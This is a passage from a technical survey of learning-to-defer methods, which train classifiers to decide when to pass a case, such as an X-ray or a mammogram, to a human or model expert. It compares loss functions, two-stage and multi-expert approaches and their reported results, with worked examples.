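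How well this method works depends on the accuracy of its two estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that its system loss exceeds the optimum by at most (1 + c) times the average error in the estimated class probabilities, summed over the classes, plus twice the average error in the estimated expert accuracy.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, keep the fee in the training loss but apply it to one class instead of all K. Only the most likely class competes with deferral, so only that class needs the extra weight c(1 − a(x)). Nobody knows in advance which class is the most likely, so their loss uses whichever one currently has the highest output:

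L(x, y, m) = −log p_y − c · 1[m ≠ y] · log(max_k p_k) − (1 − c) · 1[m = y] · log p_⊥.

In the example with 100 classes, the true label gets all the weight once the network ranks it first. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent and that the same change works for the one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax losses.

They tested it on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the system loss per 100 images, including the fees:

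| Fee | Softmax | Softmax, repaired | One-vs-all | One-vs-all, repaired | Asymmetric softmax | Asymmetric, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.18 | 20.56 | 24.69 | 22.86 | 22.11 | 21.71 |
| 0.2 | 25.37 | 22.37 | 31.45 | 23.60 | 26.30 | 22.55 |
| 0.3 | 31.65 | 23.76 | 42.66 | 23.99 | 30.65 | 23.24 |
| 0.4 | 35.32 | 24.41 | 50.65 | 25.20 | 35.11 | 23.42 |

At a fee of 0.4, both softmax systems deferred about 12% of the images, which added about 5 points in fees to each system's loss, so nearly all of the 11-point gap between them comes from wrong answers. The repaired asymmetric softmax classified 98% of the images itself, so its loss of 23.42 must be close to that of a classifier working alone. Systems trained with the original loss functions did far worse, so an ordinary classifier with no expert would have outperformed them.

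The repair matters less when there are fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 at the same fee, it lowered the softmax system's loss from 19.24 to 15.20. It also made little difference on CIFAR-100 when the fee was 0.1 and the expert was right only 75% of the time on the familiar classes (22.97 against 22.82).

Liu and colleagues did not compare their loss with subtracting the fee after training. They left out such corrections on the grounds that these require retraining and extra data, but subtracting the fee requires neither. With their loss, the model has to be retrained whenever the fee changes, so subtraction is the obvious thing to try first.

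### Learning the rule for a frozen classifier

Two-stage training avoids the problem more completely, because the fee never reaches the classifier. The classifier h is frozen, and a second model learns a score r(x), deferring when the score is positive. With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) as before, Narasimhan and colleagues use the loss

L(x, y, m) = 1[h(x) ≠ y] · φ(r(x)) + (1[m ≠ y] + c) · φ(−r(x)).

A mistake by the classifier pushes the score up. A mistake by the expert pushes it down, and so does the fee. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when

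σ(r(x)) = e(x) / (e(x) + 1 − a(x) + c).

This is above one half exactly when the classifier's expected error exceeds the expert's expected error plus the fee. At a fee of 0.15, the best value for the X-ray is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.55) = 0.56 if the hospital's model predicts "blood", so the system defers. If the model predicts "pus", the best value is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.55) = 0.48, so the system keeps the case.

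Learning this comparison directly can be easier than estimating both probabilities. In a synthetic test with linear models, learning it directly worked better than subtracting the fee from an estimated accuracy, because a linear model could not estimate the class probabilities well. Subtraction did slightly better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger photograph collection ImageNet. Both methods beat the joint losses at most rates of deferral, especially when the fee was high and the systems deferred few images.

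Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), start from a model that somebody has already trained. Their main example is a large language model, which could take weeks or months to retrain together with a deferral rule. Let q(x) be the probability that the rule gives to deferral, and κ the cost of deferring the case. For a single expert, one version of their loss is

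L(x, y, m) = −1[h(x) = y] · log(1 − q(x)) − (1 − κ) · log q(x).

Narasimhan and colleagues weight each choice by its penalty, while this loss uses its gain. Mao and colleagues write that the earlier methods do not apply to a model trained in the ordinary way. That seems too strong, because the frozen-classifier loss above gives the right rule for any classifier.

Their main contribution is a bound that covers both stages. Suppose the first stage brings the classifier's cross-entropy within ε₁ of its minimum, and the second brings the deferral loss within ε₂ of its own. If the minimizability gaps of both losses are zero, the system loss is within

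√(2ε₁) + B√ε₂

of the best possible, where B depends on the range of the deferral costs. A classifier with ε₁ = 0.02 therefore adds up to 0.2 to the bound, however well the second stage goes. The condition on the gaps matters too. It holds when the model class is rich enough to contain the best possible classifier, and in that situation joint training has no advantage anyway. For a limited classifier that has to compromise between two groups of cases, the bound promises much less.

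Mao and colleagues also prove realizable consistency, but only when the penalty for deferring is the same for every case, whether or not the expert is right. If that penalty is above zero, a system with zero loss can never defer, so the result covers only tasks that the classifier can solve alone. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) later derived two-stage losses with realizable consistency and H-consistency bounds for two experts and, under further assumptions, for more than two.

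In the 2023 paper's experiments, deferring to one expert gave modest gains. Deferring from a very small network to a somewhat larger one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.56% to 72.63% without a fee, and to 71.73% with a fee of 0.3. Mao and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose the cost function by cross-validation. The fee then controls how often the system defers and no longer measures what an expert's time is worth.

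### When the model or the expert has gaps

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, has the most recent results on frozen classifiers. Its method makes two copies of the training data, one giving more weight to cases the model handles well and the other to cases the expert handles well. A small network learns to tell the two copies apart, and the system defers an input when it looks more typical of the expert's copy.

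The weight of a case is exp(−loss/γ), where γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the loss rises. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of 0.14. For the X-ray that the hospital's model labels "blood", the average weight is 0.39 in the model's copy and 0.65 in the radiologist's, so the system defers if there is no fee.

When errors are counted as 0 or 1, the method is consistent for any given fee, provided that γ takes suitably different values for the model and the expert. With other losses, the bound has a gap when the labels are noisy. The main experiments used the same γ for both and moved the threshold to get different rates of deferral, which the theorem does not cover.

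The researchers compared the method with plain confidence, a two-stage loss from the 2023 paper, and two ways of estimating how the expert compares with the model. On clean data, all did about equally well. Differences appeared when the researchers damaged the training data by flipping labels, making some classes rare or giving the expert few examples outside a specialty. The new method was then usually best or second best. Plain confidence and the two-stage loss did extremely badly on skin images with a specialist expert. A simple estimate of whether the expert would be right and the model wrong did better than the new method on those images, but it failed on tissue images with a specialist. No method was best in every test, so it makes sense to test several on local data, particularly if the expert is a specialist.

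### CoDoC: deferring from a locked diagnostic model

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic model, even if they have the computing power, because regulators approve a fixed version and the manufacturer may not share the code or the training data. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system designed for this situation.

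CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It does not use the image. For every possible score, it estimates how much deferring would add to a weighted sum of sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity, and it defers where that amount is positive. With few cases, many cut-offs fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. In a small set of American mammograms, this worked better on new cases than searching directly for the best cut-offs.

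In British breast screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. When CoDoC deferred to the full double-reading process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity from 67.6% to 68.3%, while the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction calculated from these specificities is about 20%.

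A version that deferred to one reader needed fewer readings, only 0.15 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but whether it is depends on how much loss of sensitivity one accepts. Specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but sensitivity was 64.4%, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. The study's margin for calling a result no worse was five percentage points.

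Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening, using five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from centres in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule existed, they let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even then, it gained almost nothing, so no rule based on the confidence score alone could have done much better. A rule that also used the image might still find cases where the radiologists did better.

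All of these results come from past records in which clinicians read the images independently of the model. A radiologist who knows that a case was deferred because the model's confidence was low may read it differently.

### L2D-Clinical: deferring to a model that is sometimes worse

In *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026), the expert is GPT-5-nano, a general language model. The classifier is a version of BERT, a much smaller text model, fine-tuned on medical writing. Kondadadi and Ortega measure performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found).

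On the first task, spotting sentences that describe a harmful drug reaction, the language model was much worse than BERT, with an F1 of 0.765 against 0.911. Deferring 7% of the sentences to it still raised the combined score to 0.928. On the second task, classifying treatment outcomes, the language model was better, with 0.967 against 0.887, and deferring 16.8% of the cases to it gave a combined score of 0.980. Madras and colleagues had already tested decision-makers who were less accurate than the classifier, although Kondadadi and Ortega present deferral to an expert that is not always better as a new setting.

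The gains look smaller as error counts. On the 500 drug-reaction sentences, the reported accuracies correspond to 26 errors for BERT alone, 23 with a fixed confidence threshold and 21 with the learned rule. A perfect rule for choosing between the two models would have left 16. On the 279 treatment cases, BERT made 15 errors, the language model 9 and the combination 4. The paper's breakdown of the drug-reaction errors lists 36 remaining mistakes, which doesn't match its reported accuracy, so its details warrant some caution.

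The treatment labels may also favour the language model. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 produced them, and Kondadadi and Ortega discarded the 16% of cases on which the two models disagreed. A human expert checked 139 of the remaining labels and agreed with all of them, but the discarded cases were probably the hardest.

The deferral rule is a logistic regression on 18 features, such as BERT's confidence, the length of the text and whether it contains phrases like "caused by". It is trained to predict whether BERT will be wrong, but not whether the language model will be right. Tuning the threshold on the combined score corrects for this on average, but not case by case. If both models tend to fail on rare drug reactions, the rule will keep deferring those cases, incurring fees for answers that do not help. A natural next step would be to use the two-stage loss with the expert's mistakes included,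 which needs only the language model's answers on the training cases.

### Choosing between joint and two-stage training

Two-stage training usually needs far fewer expert answers because the deferral rule can be very small. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved CoDoC to an American screening centre whose data had not been used to train the diagnostic model, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the clinicians.

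Two-stage training also makes the rule easier to keep up to date. Fitting the rule in L2D-Clinical took less than a second of processor time, so refitting it for a new language model takes little work beyond collecting that model's answers. The rule may not need refitting when the expert changes. In the British data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions it had not been trained on.

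In two-stage training, the classifier does not adapt to the expert. The bounds of Charusaie and colleagues suggest that the resulting loss shrinks as classifiers become more flexible. Dvijotham and colleagues expect that training the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together might improve results further. Neither they nor Kondadadi and Ortega measured how much they lost by keeping the classifier fixed.

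Mozannar and colleagues warn that adaptation also leaves the classifier weak on the cases it defers. It is therefore risky to train jointly without a fee and subtract one later, because the fee returns some cases to the classifier that it may never have learned to handle. For a large pretrained model, two-stage training is the better default. Joint training makes more sense for a small classifier when there are plenty of expert answers and the expert will stay. The repaired loss of Liu and colleagues then lets the classifier train with the fee that will apply in use.

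## Choosing among several experts

A hospital usually has more than one radiologist, so a system that defers an X-ray must also choose who reads it. With J experts, the deferral rule r outputs 0 to keep the case or j to send it to expert j. Write a_j(x) for the accuracy of expert j on case x and c_j for that expert's fee. As with a single expert, the optimal system takes the option with the lowest expected loss, so it defers when

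max_j ( a_j(x) − c_j ) ≥ max_k η_k(x),

and it picks the expert with the largest a_j(x) − c_j.

In the running example, the classifier's best answer for the X-ray is right half the time. Suppose a general radiologist is right on 60% of such images for a fee of 0.02, and a chest specialist is right on 70% for a fee of 0.15. Subtracting each fee from the accuracy leaves 0.58 and 0.55, so the X-ray goes to the general radiologist. If both readings were free, it would go to the specialist.

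Adding an expert can never make the optimal system worse, because the rule can ignore anyone who isn't worth asking. But some trained systems get worse as accurate experts join the pool.

### Extending the softmax and one-vs-all losses

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both of the standard single-expert losses. Each training case now needs an answer from every expert, m_1 to m_J. In the softmax version, the network has one deferral output p_⊥j per expert, and the loss has one extra term for each expert who was right:

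L = −log p_y − Σ_j 1[m_j = y] · log p_⊥j.

The one-vs-all version asks a separate yes/no question about each expert:

L = φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + Σ_j ( 1[m_j = y] · φ(g_⊥j) + 1[m_j ≠ y] · φ(−g_⊥j) ).

Verma and colleagues proved that both are consistent and that an earlier method, a mixture of experts that Hemmer and colleagues proposed in 2022, is not.

Both losses follow a general pattern that Liu and colleagues, in *When More Experts Hurt*, credit to Mao, Mohri and Zhong. Start with a loss ℓ(g, i) for ordinary classification with K + J classes, where g is the list of scores and i is the correct class. Then apply it to the true label and again to every expert who was right:

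L = ℓ(g, y) + Σ_j 1[m_j = y] · ℓ(g, ⊥_j).

The resulting loss is consistent if ℓ is consistent for ordinary classification. Using cross-entropy as ℓ gives the softmax loss above, and using a suitable set of binary loss terms gives the one-vs-all loss.

The softmax version has the same problem with probabilities as in the single-expert case. Its estimate of expert j's accuracy is p_⊥j / (1 − Σ_i p_⊥i), which can exceed 1. The estimate also depends on the outputs for all the other experts. Suppose two experts have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4, so that the best deferral outputs are 0.3 and 0.2. If the network instead outputs 0.3 for the second expert, the estimate for the first rises from 0.6 to 0.75, even though the network's output for the first expert is correct.

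Verma and colleagues looked for this effect on CIFAR-10 with one expert who always guessed and three who became more accurate from one run to the next. As the three improved, the softmax estimate for the guesser mostly got worse. The one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate.

They also tested both losses on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, increasing the pool from two simulated experts to ten, with each added expert more accurate than the last. On the lesions and galaxies, the softmax system became less accurate than a classifier with no experts. One-vs-all never fell that low in these tests, though it did much worse in later ones.

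### Why adding good experts can lower accuracy

Liu and colleagues explain the decline by looking at the best outputs under the softmax loss. Let A(x) be the sum of all the expert accuracies on case x. The best outputs are

p_k(x) = η_k(x) / (1 + A(x)) and p_⊥j(x) = a_j(x) / (1 + A(x)).

In the running example, the outputs for pus and blood differ by 0.125 when there is one radiologist who is right 60% of the time. With eight copies of this radiologist, A is 4.8 and the difference shrinks to about 0.034. The loss is still consistent, but as with a deferral fee, a network can more easily confuse the two classes. The 2024 repair for fees does not help here, because it removes extra weight from the wrong classes, and in this case they have none.

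Liu and colleagues demonstrated the damage on ImageNet, where 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Each simulated "dog expert" specialised in five breeds, none shared with another expert. It was right on 85% or 88% of images of those breeds (the paper gives both figures) and 75% of images of other breeds, and it guessed on everything else. There was no fee for consulting an expert. As the pool grew from 4 experts to 20, the softmax system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, and the one-vs-all system's error rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

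Flattened outputs can't fully explain these numbers. The softmax system deferred about 11% of images with either pool, roughly the share that show dogs. If it sent mostly dog images to experts who are right at least 75% of the time, those images can account for only about 3 points of error, so most of the increase must come from other images. On those images the experts only guess, A is close to zero, and the best outputs are hardly flattened. The one-vs-all system's error rose most, even though its best outputs are not divided by anything.

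Montreuil and colleagues describe a second effect that fits better. The softmax loss has one term for the true label and one for each correct expert. If six of eight experts are right on a case, that case counts seven times as much in training as it would under ordinary cross-entropy. Cases that most experts get right are often easy, so training gives easy cases more weight than those where the choice between keeping the case and deferring it is close.

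In the ImageNet experiment with 20 experts, about 15 experts label a typical dog image correctly, so that image has a weight of about 16. Dogs are 12% of the images but would carry roughly two-thirds of the total weight. The network has to share its capacity between dogs and everything else, and it probably uses too little of it for the images it will have to label itself. Something similar may happen with one-vs-all, which also adds a term for every expert, although nobody has tested this directly.

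### Crediting one expert per case

Keeping only the term for the expert with the highest score would make the loss discontinuous, so Liu and colleagues reject this remedy. Suppose two experts have almost equal scores, but only the first is right. A tiny change in the scores can switch the selection from the first to the second, which removes a whole term from the loss.

Their method, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), chooses only among the experts who were right on the training case. With j* for the one with the highest score, the softmax version is

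L = −log p_y − log p_⊥j*,

and the second term drops out if every expert was wrong. When two correct experts tie, their terms are equal, so switching between them causes no jump.

The best class outputs are now η_k(x) / (1 + V(x)), where V(x) is the probability that at least one expert is right. The divisor is at most 2. If the eight radiologists always give the same answer, V is 0.6 and the gap between pus and blood returns to 0.125. If their errors are independent, V is almost 1 and the gap is 0.1.

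On ImageNet with 20 dog experts, PiCCE had an error of 41.3% with softmax and 42.3% with one-vs-all. Liu and colleagues tested it on microscope images of mouse bone that eight professional annotators had labelled. Going from two annotators to eight raised the error of the ordinary softmax loss from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%. On images of colon tissue, with two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones, adding experts raised both errors, from 1.2% to 2.0% for the softmax version of PiCCE and from 1.3% to 3.4% for the ordinary loss.

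Minimizing PiCCE always ranks the classes correctly. Liu and colleagues prove that it also finds the best expert, provided that adding this expert to any group of the others raises the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding a different expert would. This holds, for example, if the experts err independently given the label and one of them is at least as accurate as the rest on every class and strictly better on some class.

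The condition can fail when specialists are right on different cases. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look alike, and the classifier's best answer is right for 40 of them. Radiologist B is right on 45 patients and radiologist C on a different 45. Radiologist A is right on 50, half of them among B's patients and half among C's. A is the best choice, but at least one of B and C is right on 90 patients, compared with only 70 for A and C. PiCCE's loss is lowest when B and C share all the credit and A gets none, so even with unlimited data the system would defer to a radiologist who is right 45% of the time over one who is right 50% of the time.

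### Correct experts whom PiCCE does not pick

Montreuil and colleagues accept that PiCCE removes the excess weight, but they object to how it treats experts who were right without having the highest score. Only the true label and the selected expert get an upward push in training. For any other action, including these experts, the slope of the loss is twice the action's output, which is positive, so training lowers its score.

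Suppose a generalist's output is 0.3, a specialist's is 0.2, and both are right. The slope is 2 · 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 for the generalist and 2 · 0.2 = +0.4 for the specialist. Training therefore raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's, which makes the generalist more likely to be selected again.

To see whether this matters, they simulated a two-class task in which 15% of the cases belonged to a rare group. On the rare cases, the classifier and the generalist could each be right 60% of the time at best, and the specialist was right 75% of the time. On the other cases, the classifier could reach 90% and neither expert was useful. PiCCE sent no rare cases to the specialist in any of five training runs. Its system accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for one-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax, which both sent about 99% of the rare cases to the specialist.

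Liu and colleagues' condition holds in this task, so PiCCE's lowest loss would favour the specialist. But the loss has another minimum. If the generalist starts with the higher score, it gets credit for the 60% of rare cases it labels correctly, while the specialist gets credit only for the 20% that it labels correctly and the generalist doesn't. The generalist's score therefore stays higher, and gradient descent stays at this minimum.

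### Separate outputs for classes and experts

Montreuil and colleagues propose a decoupled loss, in which experts don't compete with each other or with the classes for probability. An ordinary softmax over the K class scores gives p_k, and a separate sigmoid for each expert gives u_j, the estimate of that expert's accuracy. The loss is

L = −log p_y − β · Σ_j ( 1[m_j = y] · log u_j + 1[m_j ≠ y] · log(1 − u_j) ),

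where β sets the weight of each expert's term. The system defers when the highest u_j exceeds the highest p_k.

At the minimum, p_k = η_k and u_j = a_j, so the gap between pus and blood in the running example is 0.2 for any number of radiologists. Training raises each correct expert's score by an amount that depends only on that expert's own estimate, so in the example above it would raise both the generalist's score and the specialist's.

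The design is close to earlier ones. With one expert, it has the same outputs as the network that Narasimhan and colleagues trained in 2022. As with that network, one can subtract each expert's fee after training. The design differs from one-vs-all only in its softmax for the classes and its weight β. Montreuil and colleagues also give a version for costs between 0 and 1, which trains each u_j to predict 1 minus the cost.

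The decoupled loss has an H-consistency bound of the form Γ(t) = C√t, with

C = max( 2√2, √(2/β) ).

The proof shows that if every estimated probability is within 0.05 of the truth on a given case, the chosen action is at most 0.1 worse than the best one. The rest of the proof translates errors in the estimates into excess surrogate loss.

C is about 2.83 whenever β is at least 1/4, however many experts there are. The corresponding constant for the softmax loss is √(2(J + 1)), which is larger when there are more than three experts and reaches 8.1 with 32. The guarantee with C still depends on J, because the excess loss adds up the errors in all J expert estimates. Suppose β is 1/2, the class probabilities are exact and each expert's yes/no loss is 0.001 above its minimum. The bound on the extra system loss is then 0.18 with 8 experts and 0.36 with 32.

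Montreuil and colleagues state the bound for every model class, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Their proof subtracts one inequality from another, which isn't valid in general. Suppose, for example, that two classes have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, no expert is useful, and the model can output only (0.51, 0.49) or (0.49, 0.51). The second output's surrogate loss is 0.03 higher than the first's, so the bound allows its error rate to be at most 0.51 higher, but it is actually 0.8 higher. The bound does hold for model classes that can fit any probabilities on any single input, as common linear models and neural networks can.

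### Redundant, human and model experts

The simulated experts in Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where training with the mean absolute error collapsed, added almost nothing to one another. The best was right on 70% of images, each of the others was one point less accurate than the one before, and a weaker expert was never right when a stronger one was wrong. A classifier trained alone reached about 91%, so a good system should rarely defer. The table compares the losses on this task and on the task with the rare specialist:

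| Loss | What it estimates at its minimum | Redundant experts: system accuracy with 8 and with 32 | Rare specialist: share of rare cases sent to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Class probabilities and accuracies, all divided by 1 + A | Each correct expert adds weight: 81.5%, 71.2% | 100%, but it defers 87% of all cases |
| One-vs-all | Each class probability and each accuracy separately | No shared outputs, but some decline: 90.1%, 88.0% | 98.8% |
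| Asymmetric softmax | Class probabilities and accuracies | Expert errors disturb the class scores: 86.0%, 78.3% | 98.8% |
| PiCCE | Class probabilities and the best expert's accuracy, under its condition | Credits one expert per case: 85.8%, 85.9% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | Only which action is best | Defers every image: 70.3%, 70.3% | 0%, as it never defers |
| Decoupled | Class probabilities and accuracies | Trains each expert's output separately: 91.8%, 91.9% | 99.3% |

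PiCCE was stable as the pool of experts grew, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but it was about five points worse than the classifier alone. It deferred more than a third of the images to experts who were right at most 70% of the time.

Only the decoupled loss beat the lone classifier, by about one point. That lead may be inflated because the appendix labels the figures as validation metrics, and Montreuil and colleagues used the validation images to choose which version of each network to keep and, for their own loss, to set β. If β stays fixed, the total weight of the expert terms grows with the number of experts, so training a shared network could still favor the experts at the expense of the classes. In this experiment, though, the classifier's own accuracy stayed at about 91%.

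The differences between methods nearly vanished when the experts were real people. Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which contains crowdworkers' labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. They froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer, with 5, 10 or 20 of these workers as experts. The decoupled loss reached 96.0%, 95.8% and 96.1%, and PiCCE reached 95.4%, 95.7% and 95.3%. With five workers, one-vs-all was 0.1 points behind the decoupled loss. Most of these gaps are about as large as the variation between random draws of workers.

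The paper says that only the decoupled loss preserved the classifier's quality on this task, but its table shows that PiCCE did too, at 89% for every pool size. The asymmetric softmax did not; its classifier averaged 47% with 20 workers and varied greatly between draws.

For Covertype, a task of predicting forest type from map data, the experts were five pretrained models that used different features. Always choosing the right model for each case would have been 9.8 points more accurate than using the best single model. The decoupled system reached 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone and 90.8% for PiCCE. But the decoupled system's classifier reached 94.1% by itself, so deferring lowered the accuracy, and the system beat the classifier trained alone because its own classifier was better.

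With more than a few experts, the decoupled loss is still the most sensible starting point. It gives usable probabilities for every expert and did best in these tests. One-vs-all is a reasonable second choice when there are few classes, but its ImageNet results suggest it is a poor choice for a thousand classes.

### Asking a group of experts

Rules trained with these losses all send a deferred case to one expert. If readings are cheap, it can be better to ask several people and take a vote. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 60% of X-rays like the one in the running example, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right 64.8% of the time. If each reading costs 0.05, the vote is worth 0.498 after fees, compared with 0.55 for a single reading and 0.5 for the classifier's own answer. The gain in accuracy from voting also shrinks if the radiologists tend to make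 the same mistakes, and disappears if their answers are always identical.

Verma and colleagues let the size of the group vary from case to case. They use conformal inference, a technique that turns a model's scores into sets with a guaranteed rate of coverage. Ideally the set would contain the best expert on at least a share 1 − α of cases. Nobody can observe who the best expert is on a single case, so the method works with the experts who turned out to be right:

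1. For each held-out case, rank the experts by their estimated accuracy.
2. Add up the estimates from the top until the sum includes every expert who was right, and record the sum.
3. Find a threshold that a share 1 − α of the recorded sums do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of cases.
4. For a new case, add experts from the top of the ranking until the sum of their estimates reaches the threshold.

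This method has to include weak experts who are right by luck, so the groups become too large. A second version assesses each expert separately and includes expert j if u_j + b(u_j − κ) is above a cut-off, where u_j is the expert's estimated accuracy and b and κ are constants. This favours experts whose estimate is above κ and penalises the rest. Held-out cases determine the cut-off, which limits how often the group leaves out an expert who would have been right.

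The tests used CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, each of whom was perfect on some classes. When the experts guessed on the other classes, the first version chose far too many experts, while the second chose close to the right number. Verma and colleagues then took a majority vote within each chosen group. On images that only one or two experts could label reliably, the vote was right about 90% of the time. Always asking the top five experts was right less than 80% of the time, because the guessers could outvote the others. With three or more reliable experts, the two approaches did equally well, since three votes are a majority of five.

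Asking a fixed number of experts is easier to budget for. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2026), another paper by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, develops a method for deferring to the top k experts. In 2021, Keswani and colleagues had already allowed any combination of the experts and the classifier to decide. With ten experts and a classifier there are 2,047 combinations, and a system can learn which to use only if the training data show how the experts' mistakes overlap.

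## Estimating an expert's accuracy on a single case

Training with the standard losses requires both the true label and the expert's answer for each case, and the expert's answer is often harder to get. A hospital archive shows what each patient turned out to have, but not how today's radiologists would have read the X-ray. At $10 a reading, having eight radiologists read 5,000 archived X-rays costs $400,000, and the hospital has to pay for more readings whenever another radiologist joins.

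### Filling in the missing answers

Mozannar and Sontag suggested collecting the expert's answers on a small share of the cases and using a model to fill in the rest. The model only has to predict whether the expert is right, because the softmax loss treats all wrong answers alike.

They tested the idea on the crowdworkers' labels in CIFAR-10H, fifty for each of the 10,000 photographs. Drawing one of those labels at random gave them a simulated average annotator, who was right 95.22% of the time. The system could see this annotator's answers on 5,000 photographs, and the other 5,000 were for testing. A further 50,000 photographs had only true labels. An error model learned from the first 5,000 when the annotator goes wrong and filled in a "right" or "wrong" for each of the 50,000. The system then trained on everything. All figures are percentages:

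| Training method | System accuracy | Photographs kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with answers filled in | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.20 |
| Joint, in two steps | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 |
| Separate | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 |

Separate training did slightly worse than the annotator alone. Filling in the annotator's answers gained 1.2 points over separate training, but the system consulted the annotator on 48% of photographs instead of 21%. If each consultation counts as more than about 0.04 errors, separate training has the lower system loss. Filling in the answers also explains little of the gain. The two-step system, which trained on the 50,000 photographs without any expert answers and then used the 5,000 to learn when to defer, came within 0.26 points of the system with filled-in answers. The results varied by about that much between random splits of the data.

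The error model had few mistakes to learn from, since an annotator who is right 95.22% of the time makes only about 240 on 5,000 photographs. Filling in a plain "right" or "wrong" also discards the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model accurately estimates that a radiologist reads 60% of some group of X-rays correctly. If it fills in the more likely outcome each time, it marks the radiologist as right on all of them, and the system learns an accuracy of 100%. Putting the estimate of 0.6 into the softmax loss in place of 1[m = y] avoids this, because it leaves the expected loss unchanged.

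Later methods extend the idea to several experts. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, handle missing annotations with a probabilistic model that also controls how much work each expert gets. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that generates synthetic answers for a whole group of experts from a few real answers. A system trained on the synthetic answers performed almost as well as one with full information about the experts. But synthetic answers can only reflect skills that the real ones revealed. If none of a radiologist's few readings shows a rare disease, any estimate of how well that radiologist recognises it is a guess.

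### Collecting fewer answers in the first place

In practice, records seldom contain every expert's answer to the same case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) simulates such records by giving each case to one randomly chosen member of a team of nine. Each expert answers about 2,900 cases, and no case has more than one answer, so the records cannot show how the experts' mistakes overlap.

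In the softmax loss, leaving out an expert's term has the same effect as recording a wrong answer, so an expert who saw one case in nine would look far less accurate than they are. With the one-vs-all loss, training can skip the terms of experts who weren't asked. This works as long as the choice of whom to ask was unrelated to who would have been right.

A developer who is still collecting data can choose which experts to query. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats each expert query during training as an expense, and its learning algorithm chooses which queries to make. The algorithm in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) starts by querying many doctors about each case because it has not yet estimated which ones are accurate. The number it queries drops quickly as it learns.

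The approach that needs the least expert data trains no deferral rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible labels for each case, and a short test of each expert to decide who gets the ambiguous cases. With little data, the method matched or beat learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations. But a case counts as ambiguous when the classifier is uncertain, so the system, like the older reject option, can hand over a case that the experts will probably get wrong too.

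### Experts whom the system has never seen

A system trained on one radiologist's answers may defer the wrong cases when another takes over. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a deferral rule that adapts to whoever is on duty. The new radiologist first labels a few old cases with known answers. These cases form a context set of B triples (x_b, y_b, m_b), each holding an image, its true label and the new radiologist's answer.

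One network γ turns each triple into a list of numbers, and the system averages these lists into a description of expert e:

ψ_e = (1/B) Σ_b γ(x_b, y_b, m_b).

A second network takes the new image x and the description ψ_e and outputs the deferral score g_⊥(x, ψ_e). The class scores depend only on the image. With p_⊥,e for the deferral output when expert e is on duty, the training loss adds up the usual softmax loss over the experts who labelled the case:

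L = −Σ_e ( log p_y + 1[m_e = y] · log p_⊥,e ).

The output p_y also depends on e, because the deferral score is part of the softmax. The loss is consistent, and the optimal rule is the familiar one with a(x) replaced by a(x, e), the accuracy of this particular expert. Different experts can label different training cases, so the method can use records in which each case went to only one expert.

Averaging gives every triple equal weight, although a radiologist's past readings of fluid are weak evidence of how well they recognise pus. A second version therefore uses attention to give more weight to the triples whose images resemble the new image.

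Tailor and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters of points. Two clusters each contained a single class, and the third was an even mixture of both. The three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time in every cluster. A system trained for the average expert deferred the same part of the mixed cluster to each expert, which was too much for the worst and too little for the best. Given 60 answers from the available expert, the adaptive system deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole mixed cluster to the best.

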